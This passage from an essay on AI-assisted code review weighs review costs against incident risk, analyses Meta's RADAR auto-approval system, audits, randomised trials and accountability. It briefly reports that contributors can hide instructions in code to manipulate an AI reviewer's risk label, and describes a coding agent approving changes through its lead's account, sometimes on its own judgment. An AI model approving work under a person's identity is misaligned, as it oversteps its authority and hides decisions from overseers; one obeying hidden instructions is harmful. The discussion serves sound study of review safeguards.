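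A new session may also help, because the reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the author settled on a wrong idea. The evidence is indirect. In Verma's experiments, small models that started afresh solved more tasks than those that saw their failed program. But a reviewer has to see the program, and often the author's description too, which was enough to mislead every model in the Selenium task.

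Using a different model has only a small measured benefit. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of spending more on a review by GPT-5.6 Sol. The table averages their results for bugs found before and after merging.

| Method | Bugs found in first five comments | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| A second agent improves the review | 59.6% | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 |
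| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| One review with instructions to be comprehensive | 62.7% | $1.59 |

Combining three models worked no better than running one model three times, and changing the instructions worked better than either at a quarter of the cost. The agent that combined the reviews may have dropped some findings that came from only one model. The code also came from projects with changes going back to 2015, so the experiment doesn't test whether a second model helps when the first one wrote the code.

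In a trial Osmani describes, an engineer ran four commercial review tools on 146 changes, and 93.4% of the 617 places they flagged were each flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as evidence for using different reviewers, but the figure counts flagged places, not confirmed bugs, and false alarms would also rarely coincide. The engineer also did not test whether running one tool four times would flag many different places too.

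## Which changes can go in without a person reading them?

AI review saves people little time if they still read every change themselves. A team that wants to keep up with its agents has to let some changes in unread and needs a way to choose them. One way is to weigh the time it takes to read a change against the harm that reading it would probably prevent.

### When reading a change is worth the cost

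Let p be the probability that a change does harm in production if nobody reads it, r the share of harmful changes that a reviewer catches, L the loss from a harmful change that gets through, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. A review lowers it to p·(1 − r)·L but costs c, so it is worthwhile if

p·r·L > c.

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches half of all harmful changes, and each harmful change that gets through costs $20,000. If a change has a 0.2% chance of doing harm, reviewing it prevents an expected loss of 0.002 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $20, which is less than the review costs. If the chance is 2%, the review prevents an expected loss of $200. The break-even chance is 0.5%, given by c/(r·L), where c is the cost of a review, r is the fraction of harmful changes it catches, and L is the loss from each one that gets through.

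Both p and r should describe changes that have already passed the automatic checks. If an AI reviewer has removed the obvious faults, p falls, but r probably falls too, because the remaining faults are also harder for people to see.

Incident rates differ widely between companies. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports a figure of about 5% at Amazon's Prime Video, though the two companies may count changes and incidents differently. With the r, L and c of the example, reading an average change would prevent $20 of losses at Meta and $500 at Prime Video.

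Risk also varies a lot within a company. Meta estimates it with a model called the Diff Risk Score, trained on past changes with known outcomes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of the model on changes from 2023. The version then in use was a statistical formula based on facts such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same files. The best new version was a language model trained on past changes to output 1 for those that had caused an incident and 0 for the rest. Its score for a new change is the probability it gives to "1".

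The table shows how this version distributed the incidents. The last two columns assume an overall incident rate of 0.2% and the example's values of r and L.

| Changes, ranked by score | Share of all incidents | Chance of an incident | Loss prevented by reading one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 1.05% | $105 |
| Next 5% | 16.1% | 0.64% | $64 |
| Next 40% | 46.2% | 0.23% | $23 |
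| Safest 50% | 11.5% | 0.05% | $5 |

At $50 per review, the team would read only the riskiest tenth. But this depends heavily on L, the cost of an incident. If an incident costs $1 million, reading a change from the safest half prevents an expected loss of $230, which is more than the review costs, so the team should read everything. L also differs from one change to the next, since a fault in the payment code usually costs more than one in a help page.

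A reviewer can also read only part of a change. Liu and colleagues used the risk model to highlight the two blocks of code it weighted most heavily. In changes that had caused outages, these blocks covered the faulty lines 54% of the time and made up 26% of the changed lines on average. If the cost of review is proportional to the lines read, and reviewers spot faults in the highlighted code as often as they would in a full review, the break-even point falls from 0.5% to about 0.24%. Partial reading would then make sense for some changes that don't justify a full review.

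### What a badly calibrated score does

The rule works only if p is calibrated, so that about 2% of the changes with a score of 2% do harm. Suppose a change has a true risk of 2% but a score of 0.2%. The team saves $50 by not reading it but accepts an expected loss of $200 that a review would have prevented, so it is $150 worse off. If the true risk is 0.2% and the score is 2%, the team pays $50 to prevent an expected loss of $20 and is $30 worse off. If every score is ten times too low, the team leaves changes with a true risk of up to 5% unread.

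Raw scores can be much further off than that. Incidents are so rare that a model could do well in training by always predicting no incident. To prevent this, Abreu and colleagues trained their models on one harmful change for every five harmless ones, while the real ratio was about one to 430. A model that fitted this training data perfectly would overstate the odds of harm by a factor of about 86. A raw score of 10% would then mean a real risk of about 0.13%, far below the break-even point.

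Meta mostly avoids this problem by using the score only to rank changes. A threshold of P50 lets through the half with the lowest scores. A team can use a ranking to pick the riskiest tenth for review, but not to establish that a tenth is the right share. If incidents at Prime Video were concentrated as they are at Meta, even the safest half of its changes would have a risk of about 1.15%, more than twice the break-even point. If a new coding agent doubled the risk of every change, a P50 threshold would still let half of them through. A team therefore has to check the scores against its own recent incidents.

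### Meta's RADAR, stage by stage

Meta (2022) wrote in November 2022 that every change had to go through review, "without exception". Four years later, its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) accepts many changes that no person has read. Adams and colleagues describe seven stages:

1. Source. Software determines whether a person or an automated tool wrote the change. One such tool is RACER, an AI agent that follows preset instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code.
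2. Eligibility. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts (changes that engineers later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers, and landed a minimum number of changes. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. A human author needs a suitable role or more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a group that takes turns responding to emergencies.
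3. Static rules. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that requires additional reviews. For human authors, it also excludes certain files and phrases.
4. Risk score. The threshold is P50 for runbooks with an established safety record, P20 for other AI tools and P5 for people.
5. AI reviewer. A language model reads the change and looks for safe edits, such as formatting or extra logging, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security flaws. It accepts the change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
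6. Final validation. Adams and colleagues list "deterministic validation" as the last check but barely describe it.
7. Delay. An accepted change from an automated tool waits for a set time before it lands, and a person can still reject it.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. The shop's one-character correction from ">" to ">=" would probably go to a reviewer because it alters a business rule.

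Some changes get fewer checks than usual, and others get more. Some tools apply a fixed transformation, such as renaming a function everywhere, without a language model. An engineer approves the transformation once, and the changes it produces then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. For a person's change, RADAR first checks whether the author can land it immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. A second, stricter check determines whether that reading can be skipped too. Each organisation within Meta can also set its own thresholds. One has effectively turned off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

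The 60-day record is much stronger evidence for runbooks that land many changes a day. A runbook that lands 10 a day produces 600 in that time. By the formula for random testing, 600 changes without an incident rule out only incident rates above 0.5%, more than twice Meta's average. At 2,000 a day, a record without incidents rules out rates above 0.0025%. The confidence threshold of 8 out of 10 is harder to assess, because Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with that rating turn out to be sound.

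### How much the results prove

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth as high.

RADAR selects low-risk changes, so its incident rate would be low even if its other checks caught nothing. In the table above, the safer half of changes caused incidents at about one eighth the rate of the riskier half. Stricter thresholds for some sources and the AI reviewer's bias toward edits such as formatting would widen the gap. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. If human review would have brought the rate for the same changes down to one hundredth, leaving them unread doubled their incidents.

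The denominator of these rates is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report them "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include about 204,000 changes that RADAR did not land. If all the incidents and reverts came from changes it did land, their incident rate was about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and their revert rate was just over half the rate for other changes.

For the decision rule, though, the low incident rate matters more than its cause, because a review can't prevent more harm than the unread change would have done. If other changes still cause about two incidents per thousand, the rate for these changes is one fiftieth of that, or 0.004%. With r at 0.5 and c at $50, reading such a change is worthwhile only if an incident costs more than $2.5 million. The true r may be lower still, since a footnote in the paper appears to report that experts examined all the incidents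 and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though it doesn't give the number of incidents.

The incident rate leaves out harm that nobody reports. For example, if the shop overcharges customers who spend exactly 50.00 euros, an incident may never be recorded.

Meta relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but they give only overall rates, which could hide a rise after the switch. They also report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower than with human review, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes the figure to mean 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. Some of that reduction may come from selection, because simple changes tend to close sooner anyway.

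### Random audits and randomised trials

A random audit, in which people thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that went in unread, can reveal faults that never cause an incident. If 299 audited changes contain no fault, the formula for random testing gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. At $50 each, these audits cost about $15,000, or twice that if the auditors notice only half of the faults. RADAR probably accepted about 15,000 changes a day at its peak, so auditing 2% of them would mean 300 audits a day.

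Audits work less well for rare events. Ruling out an incident rate of 0.004% would take about 75,000 audits that find no fault, so a team has to rely on production monitoring to detect incidents that rare. A sample from the whole codebase may also include very few changes to payments, so those changes need a separate audit.

A team could measure what human review adds by randomly sending half of the changes eligible to skip review to a person and comparing the outcomes. Vercel, which hosts websites, came close to doing this. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how a language model labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can skip review. Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed.

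The authors fairly concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the test could easily have missed a real one. Even if review had no effect, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group 19% of the time by chance. Engineers could also request a review whenever they wanted, and may have done so for the changes they were less sure about.

Vercel set its stopping rules in advance. For example, it would have ended the experiment if the revert rate had exceeded three times the usual 1.7%. The one change that caused an incident had a high-risk label, and a person had read and approved it. But the model labelled only 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could have skipped review unless a separate rule for protected files caught them. People who submit code can also try to manipulate the label by hiding instructions to the model in the code. Phamous and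 colleagues remove invisible characters for this reason and never let changes from first-time contributors skip review.

Meta has shown that random assignment is practical at large scale. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) randomly split 15,794 high-risk changes into two groups by identification number. One group went through the usual review, while in the other, software assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a change without resolving the risk. Over five weeks, the second group received 6% more comments and its authors abandoned 13% more changes, while processing took only 0.45% longer.

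The share of changes whose final score fell below the high-risk threshold was also 9.6% higher. That doesn't prove the code became safer, because authors knew the score and had a reason to lower it. Paraspatki and colleagues do not report incidents, though the trial was probably large enough to compare them usefully. If these changes caused incidents about 1% of the time, as in the table, each group would have had roughly 80 incidents, and a drop by half would probably have been noticeable.

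A similar trial for RADAR's safest changes would take far more work. At an incident rate of 0.004%, detecting a doubling would take roughly 600,000 changes in each group, and people would have to read every change in one group. It makes more sense to randomise changes close to the threshold, where incidents are more frequent and the need for human review is in doubt.

### Making a bad change less costly

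A team can also reduce L, the loss from each harmful change, by releasing changes in stages. Meta's canary releases, for example, let engineers roll a change back while only a few users have it.

Suppose a harmful change costs $20,000 if it reaches all users. A first stage with 1% of users reveals 90% of harmful changes, and those cost only $200 each. The average loss is then

0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,180,

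and the break-even point rises from 0.5% to about 4.6%. A change with a 2% chance of doing harm was worth reading before, but a review would now prevent an expected loss of only $22.

The calculation assumes that harm shows up quickly and that engineers can undo it. The shop's shipping fault may violate both assumptions. If the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and 1% of them total exactly 50.00 euros, a first stage with 1% of customers will include about one such order a day. That customer pays 5 euros too much, but nothing crashes. Rolling back the code doesn't refund a payment, restore deleted data or make leaked passwords secret again, so changes that can cause such harm need a high L even with a staged release.

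In Meta's trial with the extra reviewer, an author could clear the risk warning by getting approval from a recommended reviewer or by adding a way to switch the new code off. The switch lowers L but doesn't change p.

The loss also depends on the time of year. Around holidays, more people use Meta's products and fewer engineers are available to fix them, so the company used to stop most changes. It now blocks only the riskier ones, and Meta (2025) reports that it landed more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024 that it would previously have held back. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risk model flagged 16% of changes in an earlier holiday period. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes landed and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two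 thirds. Other things may have changed between the two years, but the results show that landing more changes does not have to cause more outages.

### Should a person answer for every change?

The decision rule treats review as a way to prevent losses, but many developers want more from it. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that machines can't carry responsibility, so people have to understand what they ship. If they can't keep up, one remedy is to accept fewer changes. Houck adds that review spreads knowledge and teaches junior engineers, and reports that developers do not want AI to merge code or take final accountability. All five practitioners Stolze and Strässle interviewed rejected fully autonomous workflows. One said, however, that a short-lived prototype may not need to be understood line by line, while every statement in a database migration must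 be understood precisely.

Reviewers also hold AI-written code to a stricter standard. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 86% of respondents would accept a simple cleanup by a person without further explanation if it passed the automatic tests, but only 74% would accept one by an AI.

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, replies to Houck that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. She argues that review is a poor time to discuss whether a change was the right thing to build, because the change is already finished. She also argues that engineers learn more by working in pairs and designing together beforehand, and that software can enforce rules about formatting and known security problems. She would still have people review major changes to the architecture,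 sensitive security code, anything that could do widespread damage, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and changes the team is unsure about.

Houck and Laycock disagree less than their titles suggest. Houck praises RADAR for saving human attention for the changes that need it, and Laycock's exceptions are mostly changes with a high p or a high L. They differ over what replaces the learning from routine review. Laycock gives no measurements for her alternatives, which also take up experienced engineers' time. One could add the value of shared knowledge, b, to the rule, so that a review is worthwhile if p·r·L + b > c. For a formatting change, b is close to zero. A safe but clever redesign of a central component may have a high b but a low p, so a risk score would let it through unread.

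Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged changes written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. At Vercel, people approved more than half of the changes without a comment, though some reviewers may have read the code and found nothing wrong.

An approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a financial software start-up where Manji is the technical lead. Every change there needed approval from someone other than its author. For 71 of the 263 changes merged in the study's final two weeks (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only approval through Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes deciding by itself, but GitHub's records looked the same in both cases.

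Some companies let changes go in without a person reading them but still hold an engineer accountable for each one. The software company Intercom approves over 19% of its changes with no human reviewer, according to its article *AI is approving our pull requests*. The engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it, watches it in production and rolls it back if necessary. Intercom also reports that it reverts AI-written code about a tenth as often as human-written code, but this comparison doesn't show whether unreviewed code is reverted more often than reviewed code.

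For this arrangement to work, the engineer has to understand enough to notice a problem and deal with it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose that leading AI companies have independent auditors select pieces of work and question the people responsible, who could not use AI during the questioning. A piece of work may consist of hundreds of changes. If none of those people understood a key aspect of it, development that depends on it would stop until someone could explain it.

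Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tested whether such audits prevent faults. But the audits would measure what people know about a system, which an approval record can't, and they don't require anyone to read every line.
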